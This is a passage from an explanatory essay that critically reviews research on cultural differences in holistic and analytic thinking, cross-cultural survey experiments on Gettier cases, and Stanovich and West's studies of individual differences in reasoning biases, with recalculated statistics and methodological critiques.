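The critics include Norenzayan, Heine and Henrich, whose own work depends on cultural differences being real. But when they reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, including one based on differences between countries' answers to the World Values Survey, the effects of culture became only slightly larger and the original conclusions mostly stood. Their simulations suggested that a project designed this way had little power to detect cultural variation. Many Labs 2 is therefore good evidence that results vary little from one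 student sample to the next, but weak evidence about how much East Asians and Westerners differ in reasoning.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing

A comparison between countries also assumes that a test measures the same thing in each. Suppose Koreans score 4.6 on a questionnaire about holistic thinking and Americans score 4.1. If the Korean wording raises scores by half a point among people with the same outlook, the two groups have the same outlook on average.

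Researchers check for this by testing measurement equivalence (also called measurement invariance), usually in three steps. They check that the same questions go together in each country, then that each question is equally sensitive to the underlying style, and finally that people with the same style give the same average answer wherever they live. Only the last step, called scalar equivalence, justifies comparing averages. A questionnaire can pass the first two and still give one country a higher score only because of its wording.

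Few tests of holistic thinking have been through this process. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, knew of only one study that had checked whether scores on such a questionnaire are comparable across cultures. One of the newer questionnaires is the 16-item scale in *Development and Validation of the Holistic Cognition Scale*, where Lux, Grover and Teo (2021) call the existing measures methodologically problematic. But a questionnaire can work well within each country without its average scores being comparable between countries.

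Performance tasks avoid some problems of wording but have other problems. In the framed line test, participants see a line inside a square and redraw it in a square of another size, either at the same length (the absolute task) or in the same proportion to the square (the relative task). Holistic thinkers should do relatively well at the relative task, and analytic thinkers at the absolute task. According to Lacko and colleagues, only two studies had checked whether the test's items agree with one another, and both found the agreement inadequate. Other tasks use reaction times, which also depend on how quickly people move and how careful they are, so a group that checks its answers more carefully might appear to have a different style of thought.

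Lacko and colleagues tested six instruments on 392 Czech adults, in two rounds. Tests built on redrawing lines in frames looked unreliable, and scores were related to intelligence, which a measure of cognitive style should not be. The questionnaire's items did not group together as its design required. Tests that ask people to find simple shapes inside complex ones, or to read large figures made of small ones, did better. Because the study covered only one country, it can't show that any instrument works equally well elsewhere, but it does show that some popular instruments have problems even before they are translated for a second population.

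### Farmers, fishers and herders in Turkey

Comparing communities within one country removes the need for translation. It also allows a test of the proposed link between social life and reasoning. Researchers call the social side of this link social orientation, which is how far people see themselves as independent or as connected to others. How people make a living could affect social orientation, because only some work requires cooperation.

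Uskul, Kitayama and Nisbett (2008), in *Ecocultural basis of cognition*, tested this with 49 tea farmers, 51 people from fishing communities and 45 herders in villages near Turkey's eastern Black Sea coast. Farmers depend on family labour and stay on their land, and fishing crews work together on small boats. Herders make more decisions alone and can move their animals. The groups were similar in age, schooling and the proportions of men and women, but herders were poorer, so the researchers adjusted for this.

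On the framed line test, farmers and fishers were more accurate than herders at drawing the line in proportion (p = .03), and herders were more accurate at reproducing its length (p = .02). Because each did better at one task, a difference in overall ability or effort cannot explain the result.

Participants also saw 18 sets of three pictures, such as a glove, a scarf and a hand, and said which two went together. Pairing the glove with the hand counts as relational, and pairing it with the scarf counts as categorical. Farmers and fishers chose relational pairs more often than herders did (*d* of about 0.5, calculated from the published test statistics). They also used the rule less than herders did on ten sets of drawings from the flower task (*d* of about 0.4).

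All three communities nonetheless leaned the same way on each task. They mostly paired objects by relationship, which counts as holistic, and mostly sorted the flowers by the rule, which counts as analytic. A tea farmer who did both would be hard to classify as a holistic or an analytic thinker. Calling farmers "more holistic than herders" compares the groups on one task at a time and doesn't describe what most farmers do.

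The design held nationality and language constant, but the farmers and fishers lived in Rize, while the herders lived in a mountainous district of the neighbouring province of Artvin. Anything else that distinguishes that district, such as its remoteness or its schools, could explain why the herders differed. The researchers also did not report measuring how interdependent each participant was, but inferred it from the kind of work. This left them some choice in how to classify fishing, which earlier writers had grouped with hunting as work that encourages independence. Uskul and colleagues correctly predicted the opposite for fishing in crews, but the same theory could have accommodated independent fishers if the boats had been smaller.

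Men and women gave similar results, although men do most of the fishing and herding. Uskul and colleagues suggest that a community's main occupation affects everyone who lives there, whatever work they do themselves.

### Rice and wheat in China

Thomas Talhelm and colleagues applied similar reasoning to China in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture* (2014). Rice paddies need shared irrigation and about twice as much labour as wheat, so rice farmers have to cooperate more. Among 1,162 university students, those from the rice-growing south were more interdependent and holistic than those from the wheat-growing north. Hu and Yuan (2015) objected in a commentary that the analysis had grouped corn and soybeans with wheat. If so, it compared rice with all other crops. A more basic problem is that northern and southern China also differ in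 climate, history and family institutions.

Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, avoided much of this by comparing two state farms that the Chinese government founded in the 1950s, 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in the north. One was low enough beside the Yellow River to grow rice, while most of the other was too high to irrigate cheaply and grew wheat. Officials assigned veterans, young people and other citizens to the farms, apparently without regard to experience. In 1960, for instance, they sent young people from a rice-growing province to the two farms in nearly equal numbers. Over 99% of the farmers tested were born in wheat-growing provinces.

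Talhelm and Dong tested 104 farmers on the rice farm and 130 on the wheat farm. Rice farmers favoured a friend over a stranger in imagined business deals more than wheat farmers did. They drew themselves smaller relative to their family in a diagram of their relationships, although a similar diagram of friends showed no clear difference. On 14 sets of three pictures, they made more relational pairings, such as a rabbit with a carrot instead of a cat (r = .15, or a *d* of about 0.3).

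The picture result, the one that concerns reasoning, is the least secure of the positive findings. It appears only after adjusting for differences between the farmers, such as age and their mothers' education. Without adjustment or matching, the difference was close to zero (r = .04, p = .52). A reasonable explanation is that these differences hid an effect of rice, since older farmers and those with better-educated mothers made more relational pairings, and the rice farmers were slightly younger and had less-educated mothers. Still, the researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they reported four outcomes. The usual strict correction for four tests requires p below .0125. The loyalty and family results meet that threshold, but the picture result (p = .025) does not.

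Another problem is that the study compared only two farms. Any lasting difference between them, such as the character of an early leader, would look like an effect of the crop, even with a larger sample of farmers. Talhelm and Dong reduce this worry by showing that the farms belonged to the same state organisation and adopted major policies within months of each other. But the natural experiment would be far more convincing with ten farms of each kind.

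The effect of rice, if it is real, was also small compared with other differences within China. Farmers on the two farms chose relational pairs almost 90% of the time. Talhelm and Dong report that Chinese students often choose them about 75% of the time and American students about 60%. The gap between these farmers and Chinese students is therefore about as large as the gap between Chinese and American students, so treating Chinese students as typical of their country would substantially misjudge these farmers. On the farms, age (r = .44) predicted the answers much better than the crop did.

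A water shortage had led the rice farm to rotate about a third of its farmers onto dry crops each year, which allowed a test of whether growing rice affects the individual farmer's thinking. Farmers who grew less rice that year thought no less holistically than their neighbours. One year may be too short to undo decades of experience with rice, but the result also fits the suggestion that these habits of thought are shared across the community.

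Attempts to produce the effect in a laboratory have had mixed results. Uskul and colleagues cite experiments in which Westerners attended more to context after circling words like "we" and "our" in a text. Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi (2017), in *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity*, found that prompting people with independent or interdependent activity had no effect on psychological processes that vary between cultures. This is weak evidence about the effects of a lifetime of farming, but it weakens the support for a direct link between feeling interdependent and thinking holistically.

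### Groups with a style and people without one

*Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether individuals have a general style of thought, using ten measures of social orientation and ten of cognitive style. Scores differed between cultures and social classes in the expected directions, but the measures hardly correlated with each other among individuals within a group.

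This sounds contradictory, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose that on each of two tasks, 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer holistically, and that within each group a person's answer on one task has no connection with the answer on the other. With 100 people in each group, we would expect:

| | Holistic on both tasks | First task only | Second task only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
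| Group A | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Group B | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |

In group A, 60 people answer holistically on the first task, and 36 of them (60%) also do so on the second. Of the other 40 people, 24 (also 60%) answer holistically on the second. Within the group, a person's first answer therefore doesn't help predict their second, although the two groups differ by 20 percentage points on both tasks. Even with the groups combined, the correlation between the tasks is only 0.04.

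Suppose there are ten such tasks. Members of A give six holistic answers on average and members of B give four, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 in each group. The difference between the groups is large for total scores (*d* of about 1.3) but only about 0.4 for any single task, because adding up unrelated tasks averages out individual quirks and leaves the group difference. Yet fewer than 1% of group A answer holistically on all ten, so a researcher who looked only at the totals would see a clear cultural style and miss that almost nobody has it consistently.

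Poor measurement may partly explain the low correlations. Random error multiplies the true correlation between two tests by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the tests' reliabilities, the share of the variation in each test's scores that isn't noise. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 shows up as 0.2. Lacko and colleagues report that the internal consistency of the tasks used by Na and colleagues, one estimate of reliability, ranged from 0.24 to 0.96. Even a strong correlation between two tasks at the bottom of that range would be hard to detect. Noise can explain much less of the low correlations between tasks near the top.

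Perhaps there was also no reason to expect the tasks to correlate. Drawing lines in frames, explaining behaviour and pairing pictures may simply be different activities. Cultures also differ in wealth, schooling and other ways, and each difference could affect a different task. On that view, "holistic" is a convenient name for a list of habits that are more common in some places than others and may have no single cause.

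Either way, the finding fits poorly with the idea that a person's own interdependence makes that person think holistically, since the more interdependent people within a group should then also think more holistically. It fits better with community-level explanations. A village might teach its children to value loyalty and, separately, to group things by use, and different children might take up different lessons. This would be consistent with the results for women in Turkish fishing villages and for rice farmers who grew other crops for a year, but it would not show that cooperation led the village to teach both.

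Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020) later proposed, in *Culture and personality revisited*, that individuals have stable profiles. One person might be consistently holistic about categories and analytic about causes, and another the reverse. They tested 233 Americans and 433 Japanese on a wide range of measures. If people do have such profiles, a researcher who wants to know how someone handles a particular kind of problem would do better to watch that person handle it than to rely on their nationality or on how they sort flowers.

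## Survey experiments on what counts as knowledge

Philosophers have often defined knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, people know something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. Philosophers now use the name "Gettier case" for any story in which a justified belief is true only by luck.

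In one version, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob is right, and he has a good reason for his belief, but the reason concerns a car Jill no longer has. If she had bought a Toyota, he would have believed the same thing for the same reason and been wrong. Most philosophers conclude that Bob doesn't know that Jill drives an American car, and that knowledge therefore requires more than justified true belief.

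Survey experiments test whether other people agree by asking participants to read a short story (a vignette) and say whether the character really knows something or only believes it. Different answers across cultures would be fairly direct evidence that cultures have different standards for knowledge.

### The Rutgers surveys

Weinberg and colleagues expected East Asians to be more likely than Westerners to say that Bob knows, because Gettier cases closely resemble ordinary knowledge and Nisbett's research suggested that East Asians rely more on resemblance. They also had a reason to compare social classes. When Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about disgusting but harmless acts, moral judgments usually differed more between classes than between the two countries.

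The comparisons by ancestry used students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Besides the Buick story, some students read one of three "Truetemp" stories. In the first, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, but he is unaware of the change. He correctly believes that his room is 71 degrees. The story tests whether a reliable process is enough for knowledge, or whether people also need a reason to trust it. In the second version, scientists sent by the elders of a man's community rewire his brain. In the third, a meteor changes the brains of everyone on an island. Weinberg and colleagues thought Westerners, being more individualistic, would be more willing to say that someone had knowledge when nobody else shared his ability.

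Two other stories raised the possibility of deception. In one, a man at the zoo correctly identifies a zebra but could not have told it apart from a cleverly disguised mule. In the other, Jim believes, based on evidence he has seen, that nicotine without smoking doesn't cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence, but they didn't.

For the comparison by class, the researchers approached adults near shops in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and offered them McDonald's gift certificates. They compared people who had never attended college with people who had at least a year of it.

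| Story | Number answering "really knows" | Comparison group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truetemp, rock | Western: 61 of 189 (32%) | East Asian: 3 of 25 (12%) | .04 |
| Truetemp, elders | Western: 77 of 217 (35%) | East Asian: 5 of 20 (25%) | above .3 |
| Truetemp, island | Western: 2 of 10 (20%) | East Asian: 10 of 31 (32%) | above .3 |
| Buick | Western: 17 of 66 (26%) | East Asian: 13 of 23 (57%) | .01 |
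| Buick | Western: 17 of 66 (26%) | South Asian: 14 of 23 (61%) | .004 |
| Zebra | Western: 19 of 62 (31%) | South Asian: 12 of 24 (50%) | .13 |
| Cancer conspiracy | Western: 7 of 66 (11%) | South Asian: 7 of 23 (30%) | .04 |
| Zebra | Some college: 4 of 34 (12%) | No college: 8 of 24 (33%) | .06 |
| Cancer conspiracy | Some college: 6 of 35 (17%) | No college: 12 of 24 (50%) | .01 |

The counts come from the paper's appendix, but the *p* values are recalculated. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which should add the probability of the observed result to the probabilities of all other results that are no more likely. The published values appear to include only the observed result's probability, which makes them too small. For the Buick story, the published value for the comparison between Westerners and East Asians is .006, while the usual two-sided test gives .01. Both zebra results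 were significant as published, but neither is after the correction.

The Buick result survives, but it rests on only 23 East Asians. If two of them had answered differently, it would not have been statistically significant. The gap was 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 54, so the data are consistent with either a modest difference or a very large one.

The results for South Asians need extra caution because nobody had predicted them. Weinberg and colleagues had set these students' answers aside and analysed them only after seeing the striking result for East Asians. The zebra and cancer stories had shown no significant difference between Westerners and East Asians. When researchers compare several groups on several stories, some differences will pass the 5% threshold by chance.

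The Truetemp stories also provide little support for the idea that East Asians are more sensitive to what a community shares. Weinberg and colleagues stressed that the difference was significant in the rock version but disappeared when the elders were involved. But the gap only fell from 20 points to 10, a drop that could easily be chance in samples this small. The contrast between the rock and island versions is larger (*p* of about .05, if we treat the versions as separate samples), but only ten Westerners read the island version. Most participants in every group denied knowledge in all three stories.

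Participants might also have understood the question differently, since English speakers sometimes say "I just knew it" when they mean only that they felt sure. To check for this, the researchers described Dave, who sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads. He is right about half the time at these times, and this time he is right. Only 2 of 61 Westerners and none of 8 East Asians said that Dave knew. Almost nobody in the comparison of social classes said so either. Weinberg and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that everyday ideas about knowledge may have a universal core.

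But the check rules out only one misunderstanding. Ernest Sosa has suggested that the groups might simply use "know" for different things, without actually disagreeing. Other critics doubt that quick survey answers reveal people's considered judgments. Weinberg and colleagues replied that some students had written explanations beside their answers, but admitted they had not tested what people think after long reflection. They used the surveys to challenge philosophers who build theories of knowledge on their own intuitions.

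### Repeating the Buick story

In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015), Kim and Yuan review two earlier studies that asked more people about Bob. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues (2013) tested 21 East Asians at a Canadian university. Hamid Seyedsayamdost used four samples, and the one that stayed closest to the original method included 42 East Asians. In both studies, most East Asians and most Westerners denied that Bob knows. Seyedsayamdost also found no significant difference between socioeconomic groups.

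Both attempts differed from the original study. Nagel's participants could answer that the story was unclear, and they had already read sixteen other cases before this one. Seyedsayamdost's participants were mainly in Britain, where Buicks are less familiar. For one of his samples, he changed the cars to a Toyota and a Honda and asked whether Jill drove a Japanese car.

Kim and Yuan therefore used the original wording and surveyed students in person in the same part of the United States. They collected complete answers from 202 Yale students, including 82 East Asians and 58 Caucasians. Of the East Asians, 85.4% answered that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, compared with 86.2% of the Caucasians. On a scale that also took confidence into account, from −7 (certain that Bob only believes) to 7 (certain that he knows), East Asians averaged −3.63 and Caucasians −3.60.

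The study is much stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result alone, because it rules out a difference as large as the original 31 points, at least among students like these. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published percentages, runs from about 11 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a difference of 5 or 10 points remains possible.

One could object that Yale's East Asian students had grown up with Western ideas about knowledge, but Kim and Yuan point out that the same would apply to the Rutgers students. They also found little difference by first language among the East Asians. Of the 45 whose first language was English, 87% denied knowledge, compared with 84% of the other 37. However, all of them were students at the same American university, so the result doesn't show how people in Seoul or Beijing would answer. Kim and Yuan also left South Asians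 out of their analysis.

In 2017 Stich, who had helped run the Rutgers surveys, worked with Edouard Machery and colleagues to test people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. This time, participants in all four countries tended to say that the person in a Gettier case lacked knowledge, according to Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) in *Registered Replication Report*. Machery and colleagues concluded that humans share a core "folk epistemology", or everyday understanding of knowledge, in which justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge.

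This evidence covers a much wider range of people than the American student surveys, but Hall and colleagues identify a weakness in the design. To show that luck leads people to deny knowledge, researchers must compare a Gettier case with an ordinary case of knowledge. Most of the cross-cultural studies didn't match the two closely, and one by Machery's group used different stories about different people. Participants might then deny knowledge in the Gettier case because of some other detail, such as how competent the character seems. The mismatch matters less for comparing countries, since everyone reads the same stories, but it makes the shared judgment harder to interpret.

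### A larger test with matched stories

Hall and colleagues addressed this problem by changing as little as possible between versions of a story. They started from an experiment by John Turri and colleagues (2015) about Darrel, an ecologist trying to identify a squirrel. In the ordinary version, he identifies it correctly and nothing is unusual. In the Gettier version, he is also correct, but the squirrel is the only one of its species among many animals of a nearly identical one, so he could easily have been wrong. In the false-belief version, he mistakes one of those other animals for the squirrel.

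The researchers added two stories with the same structure. Gerald correctly identifies a real building among convincing fakes, and Emma picks a real diamond among imitations. These stories differ from the Buick case because Darrel bases his belief on the real squirrel in front of him, while Bob bases his on a car that Jill no longer has. It is less obvious that Darrel lacks knowledge, so the results don't directly show how people would judge Bob.

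Each participant read all three stories, one in each version, in randomly chosen combinations. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, but most answers fell near one end or the other. The researchers therefore counted answers of 60 or more as "knows" and 40 or less as "believes", and dropped the few in between. They had registered their hypotheses and design in advance, but changed parts of the analysis after seeing how the answers clustered.

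| Story | Ordinary case: "knows" | Gettier case: "knows" | False belief: "knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel (squirrel) | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald (building) | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma (diamond) | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

People granted knowledge less often in the Gettier version of every story. Over all three stories, the number of people who said "knows" for each person who said "believes" was 1.86 times as high in ordinary cases as in Gettier cases (an odds ratio of 1.86). The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing participants as 1.86 times more likely to grant knowledge, since 57% is only about 1.3 times 43%.

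Turri and colleagues had reported no significant difference between the ordinary and Gettier versions of Darrel's story. But their odds ratio was 2.00, slightly larger than the one in the replication. They had only 135 participants, divided between three versions, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 5.21 and they could not tell a sizeable effect from none. Their result should not have been taken as evidence that luck makes no difference.

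But the effect is modest. Participants granted knowledge in Gettier cases about three quarters as often as in ordinary ones, and far more often than when the belief was false. In the Darrel vignette, a clear majority granted knowledge even in the Gettier version. Hall and colleagues say that the intuition that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge was not common in their study.

### Why the story mattered

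The answers depended more on which story people read than on whether luck was involved. In ordinary cases, 71% said that Darrel knew but only 35% said that Emma did, a gap of 36 points, while the average gap between ordinary and Gettier cases was 14 points. More people said that Darrel knew in the Gettier version than said that Emma knew in the ordinary one.

The likely explanation for this is that people considered how competent the character was, as well as whether the belief was justified, true and not lucky. Every version of Emma's story mentioned that she couldn't tell a real diamond from a fake, while Darrel was a professional ecologist. Some of the research teams also ran an experiment that varied a character's expertise, and participants attributed knowledge to experts more often. Participants may also have known more about shopping than about squirrels, which would have made it easier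 to think of checks Emma should have made. Hall and colleagues didn't vary how familiar the topic was, so this second explanation is a guess.

Across the three stories, 43% of answers denied knowledge even in the ordinary cases. This doesn't show that nearly half of people have an unusual concept of knowledge. Participants could reasonably deny that Emma can recognise a diamond, since the story had just mentioned that she can't. The denials might also reflect the choice participants faced, because someone asked whether Darrel knows or only believes may start to look for a reason to doubt him. Hall and colleagues also asked whether the character knew or only felt that he knew, and the differences between the versions followed the same pattern.

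Participants also said whether the character's right or wrong answer was due to luck or ability. In Gettier cases, 66% chose luck, compared with 45% in ordinary cases. Hall and colleagues report that these judgments did not change the size of the Gettier effect. Among people who credited ability, 73% said the character had knowledge in ordinary cases and 66% said so in Gettier cases. Among those who credited luck, the figures were 38% and 31%.

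These percentages do suggest a role for luck, though. The gap was 7 points within each group, but 14 points overall. The other 7 points arose because more people saw luck in the Gettier cases, and people who saw luck were much less willing to grant knowledge. We can't tell which judgment came first, because participants rated luck after answering the knowledge question, and some may have chosen luck to justify that answer.

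Other kinds of Gettier case produce different results. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman (2012) used stories in which someone replaces an object with a copy after a person has seen it. Participants attributed knowledge to that person about as often as in ordinary cases. Turri and colleagues found that participants were less willing to do so in a similar story. A difference between two countries on a single vignette could therefore reflect how each population reads that vignette, and might not extend to other Gettier cases.

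### What the international sample can show

Hall and colleagues collected data at 37 sites in 19 countries and territories. The paper reports 4,826 participants after exclusions in its text and tables, but 4,724 in its abstract. About 70% were White, 71% were women, and most were students. Nearly a third were in the United States and another 16% in Germany. No site was in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The East and Southeast Asian sites, in Taiwan and Singapore, together had only 141 participants, about 3% of the total.

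The exclusions made the sample less diverse. Of the 9,440 people who completed the survey, the researchers excluded 49%, mostly because they skipped or wrongly answered at least one question about what had happened in the stories. Losses were much heavier in some places, with Taiwan's sample falling from 452 participants to 89 and Türkiye's from 304 to 77. Part of Taiwan's loss may have come from its minimum age of 20, compared with 18 elsewhere, which would rule out many first-year students.

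Such exclusions help ensure that people are judging the same story, but they can hide cultural differences. If people in one country are less willing to accept the premises of an artificial story, like the Kpelle man who would not draw conclusions about a stranger, they would tend to fail the comprehension questions. Those who remained would be people who read stories much as the researchers do. Hall and colleagues found similar overall results when they excluded people only from the stories they had misunderstood. This is reassuring about the average effect, but it doesn't show whether the exclusions changed the comparison between countries.

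The researchers also concluded that results were consistent across sites, because allowing for differences between sites did not improve their statistical model's fit. However, the main models let sites differ only in their intercepts. A site's intercept represents how willing people there are to say "knows", averaged over the three versions, rather than how much luck affects their answers.

For example, suppose 60% of people at one site grant knowledge in ordinary cases and 40% in Gettier cases, while at another site 50% do so in both. If the two sites agree about false beliefs, they have the same average and so about the same intercept, even though luck lowers the rate by 20 percentage points at the first site and not at all at the second. Testing for this requires a model in which the gap itself can vary by site (a random slope). Hall and colleagues report no such model in the paper. Their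 closest test compared people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk with people recruited by the research teams, and found no significant difference in the Gettier effect.

Even with the right model, we could learn little from any single site. A typical site had about 81 participants, which would give a margin of error of roughly 15 points around a 14-point gap. Pooling the sites could still show how much the true gap varies. So far, the study is good evidence that luck makes people less willing to grant knowledge on average, and that sites differ little in how readily people grant it overall. It is much weaker evidence that luck has the same effect everywhere.

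The sample is also a poor test of the effects of class and education, because most participants were at university. The Rutgers comparison had included people who never went to college. In this sample, participants with more schooling were very slightly less likely to attribute knowledge, but a small effect of education among students doesn't rule out a larger difference between students and everyone else.

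### Whether philosophical intuitions are stable

The philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that intuitions about philosophical questions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Results for the Buick story support his view, since a striking difference in a small sample disappeared in larger ones. Using a list of replications compiled by Christian Mott in 2014, Kim and Yuan calculated that 85% of the experimental philosophy studies that reported a demographic effect had failed to replicate, compared with about 14% of those that reported no such effect.

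These figures are a reason not to trust any single report of a cultural difference, but they don't show how common real differences are, because researchers don't choose which studies to repeat at random. A surprising difference based on 23 people is an obvious candidate for replication.

Stich and Machery rejected Knobe's conclusion in a 2023 reply, arguing that he had misrepresented the research. Their position is compatible with their own evidence that people in different countries respond similarly to Gettier cases, because one shared judgment doesn't show that people agree about morality, free will or other kinds of knowledge. Haidt's finding about class and disgusting acts, for instance, concerns moral judgments, so we have no reason to doubt it just because the Buick result failed to replicate.

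Part of the disagreement depends on what "stable" means. An effect could point in the same direction in every country and still differ greatly in size. For example, luck might reduce the share of people who say someone has knowledge from 80% to 40% in one country, but only from 60% to 55% in another. A researcher looking for a universal tendency would find one, but the difference in size would be important for predicting people's answers.

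Groups can give similar answers overall even when their members disagree a great deal. In the Gettier version of Gerald's story, participants split almost exactly in half. After accounting for the story and its version, Hall and colleagues found no sign that some participants were generally more willing than others to say that someone "knows" something, so knowing how a person judged Gerald's case would have helped little in predicting how they judged Emma's. With only three answers from each person, though, they could have missed a weak tendency.

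## Test batteries that measure individual susceptibility to bias

On most problems that psychologists use to demonstrate cognitive biases, some people give the normative answer, the one that logic, probability theory or decision theory prescribes. The debate over human rationality has mainly concerned the most common answer, but Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) treat the exceptions as evidence in *Individual differences in reasoning*. If we know who gives the normative answer, and what else those people do well, we can test explanations of why everyone else answers differently.

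### Four explanations that spare people's rationality

Stanovich and West consider four ways to explain, without calling anyone irrational, why people's behaviour departs from norms of reasoning. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of differences between people.

| Explanation | Why the answer departs from the norm | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Performance error | Attention or memory lapsed for a moment | Errors on one task are unrelated to errors on others |
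| Computational limit | The problem needs more mental capacity than the person has | Abler people make fewer errors |
| Wrong norm | The experimenter's standard doesn't fit the problem | Abler people give the "correct" answer no more often, or less often |
| Different construal | The person sensibly answers a different question | Abler people favour the other reading at least as often |

The last two predictions depend on the assumption that the better people understand a problem, the more likely they are to answer it appropriately. Stanovich and West call this the understanding/acceptance principle and take it from 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky.

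To test the predictions, they gave American students several reasoning tasks and compared the results with scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, as a measure of cognitive ability. In one task, students judged whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was hard to believe. In another, they weighed a large survey of car buyers against one friend's emotional testimony. In the larger of two studies, with about 528 students, SAT scores correlated with performance on all seven tasks. The correlations ranged from .41 for the argument task to .17 for avoiding outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well.

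If errors were only momentary lapses, a student's errors on one task would not help predict errors on another. Stanovich and West report correlations between tasks of .25 to .40, but this range can't hold for every pair. The sum of the seven scores correlated .547 with the SAT. For standardized scores, the correlation of a sum with an outside measure is

Σ*r* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where Σ*r* is the total of the separate correlations, *k* is the number of tasks and *ρ* is the average correlation between two tasks. Here Σ*r* is about 2.0 and *k* is 7, so *ρ* must be about .15. That is enough to reject the idea that all errors are lapses, but it also means that two bias tasks typically have little in common.

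Computational limits explain part of the gap. But the limits were not absolute, because on every task some students with SAT scores below their university's average gave the normative answer. SAT scores also accounted for only about 30% of the variance in the combined score. Some of the rest is noise, but the tasks still correlated with each other after the effect of ability was removed. The remaining variation was also related to questionnaire measures of thinking style, such as how willing people are to consider evidence against their own views. Stanovich and West conclude that people differ in how rationally they think, as well as in how much they can compute.

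### Linda and the medical test

The other two explanations are easier to assess with particular problems. In the best-known one, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. They then rank eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. Ranking it higher is called the conjunction fallacy.

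Critics argue that participants who see both statements may take the shorter one to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this by adding the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell from 85% to 57%, so misreading probably explains some of the errors but not most.

Stanovich and West gave the problem to 150 students, and 121 of them committed the fallacy. Those 121 students' SAT scores averaged 82 points lower than those of the 29 who avoided it (*d* of about 0.75). If the critics' reading reflects good sense about conversation, more able students should adopt it at least as often as others, but they gave the answer it implies less often. Even in the top quarter for ability, 56% committed the fallacy, compared with about 89% of the remaining students (calculated from the overall rate).

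A medical problem produced the opposite pattern. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a virus, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, explain that among 1,000 people, the one with the virus and about 50 of the other 999 would test positive. The probability is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%, although the most common answer is 95%.

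In the 1990s, they gave students a version of this problem about AIDS. They counted answers below 10% as normative, but the students who gave those answers had lower cognitive ability than those who answered above 90%. They found the same pattern with a problem about a hit-and-run accident, in which 85% of a city's cabs are green, 15% are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12/29, or 41%, but students with higher cognitive ability tended to answer above 70%.

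The understanding/acceptance principle implies that these results count against applying the norm. Several philosophers had already argued that a base rate, such as the overall frequency of a disease or a cab colour, is too general to bear on a particular case.

But the scoring suggests a simpler explanation. A student who was confused by the medical problem and copied the 5% from the question would have counted as giving the normative answer. In the cab problem, any answer from 30% to 70% counted, including a guess of 50%. The "normative" group may therefore have combined a few students who reasoned correctly with others who were confused or guessing. This would explain why the medical problem's "normative" group relied least on statistics in problems like the one about cars. The pattern also partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the term "false positive rate" from the wording.

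Lucky guesses can't explain the results of another experiment. In *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (1998), Stanovich and West asked students what a doctor needs to know to decide whether a patient with a red rash has a fictional disease. About 54% wanted to know how often people without the disease have the rash, and these students had higher SAT scores than the others. About 42% wanted to know how common the disease is, and their scores were no higher than those of the students who didn't.

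Yet the doctor needs both facts. If 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it have the rash, a patient with the rash has a 50% chance of having the disease when one person in ten has it, but less than a 1% chance when one in a thousand does. The better explanation for this result is that able students had not learned why base rates matter. If so, the principle fails where even able people lack the relevant knowledge. Stanovich and West's later article is consistent with this explanation, since it treats 2% as correct and attributes such errors to gaps in knowledge.

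### Whether ability can show which answer is right

Several critics objected that correlations with intelligence can't establish a norm, since nobody would give up a theorem of probability because intelligent people disagreed with it. Stanovich and West agree, but say they are asking the narrower question of whether a given norm fits a given problem as participants understand it. They regard the correlations as weak evidence, useful mainly because argument alone has failed to settle many of these disputes.

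Their evidence comes from the fact that scores on tests of different mental abilities almost always correlate positively. If an experimenter has marked the wrong answer as correct, we would instead expect abler people to give that answer less often. Critics also suspected that the argument was circular, since both the SAT and the bias tasks test reasoning. Stanovich and West reply that nobody disputes the answer key of a vocabulary test, and that even a vocabulary checklist predicts answers to the Linda problem.

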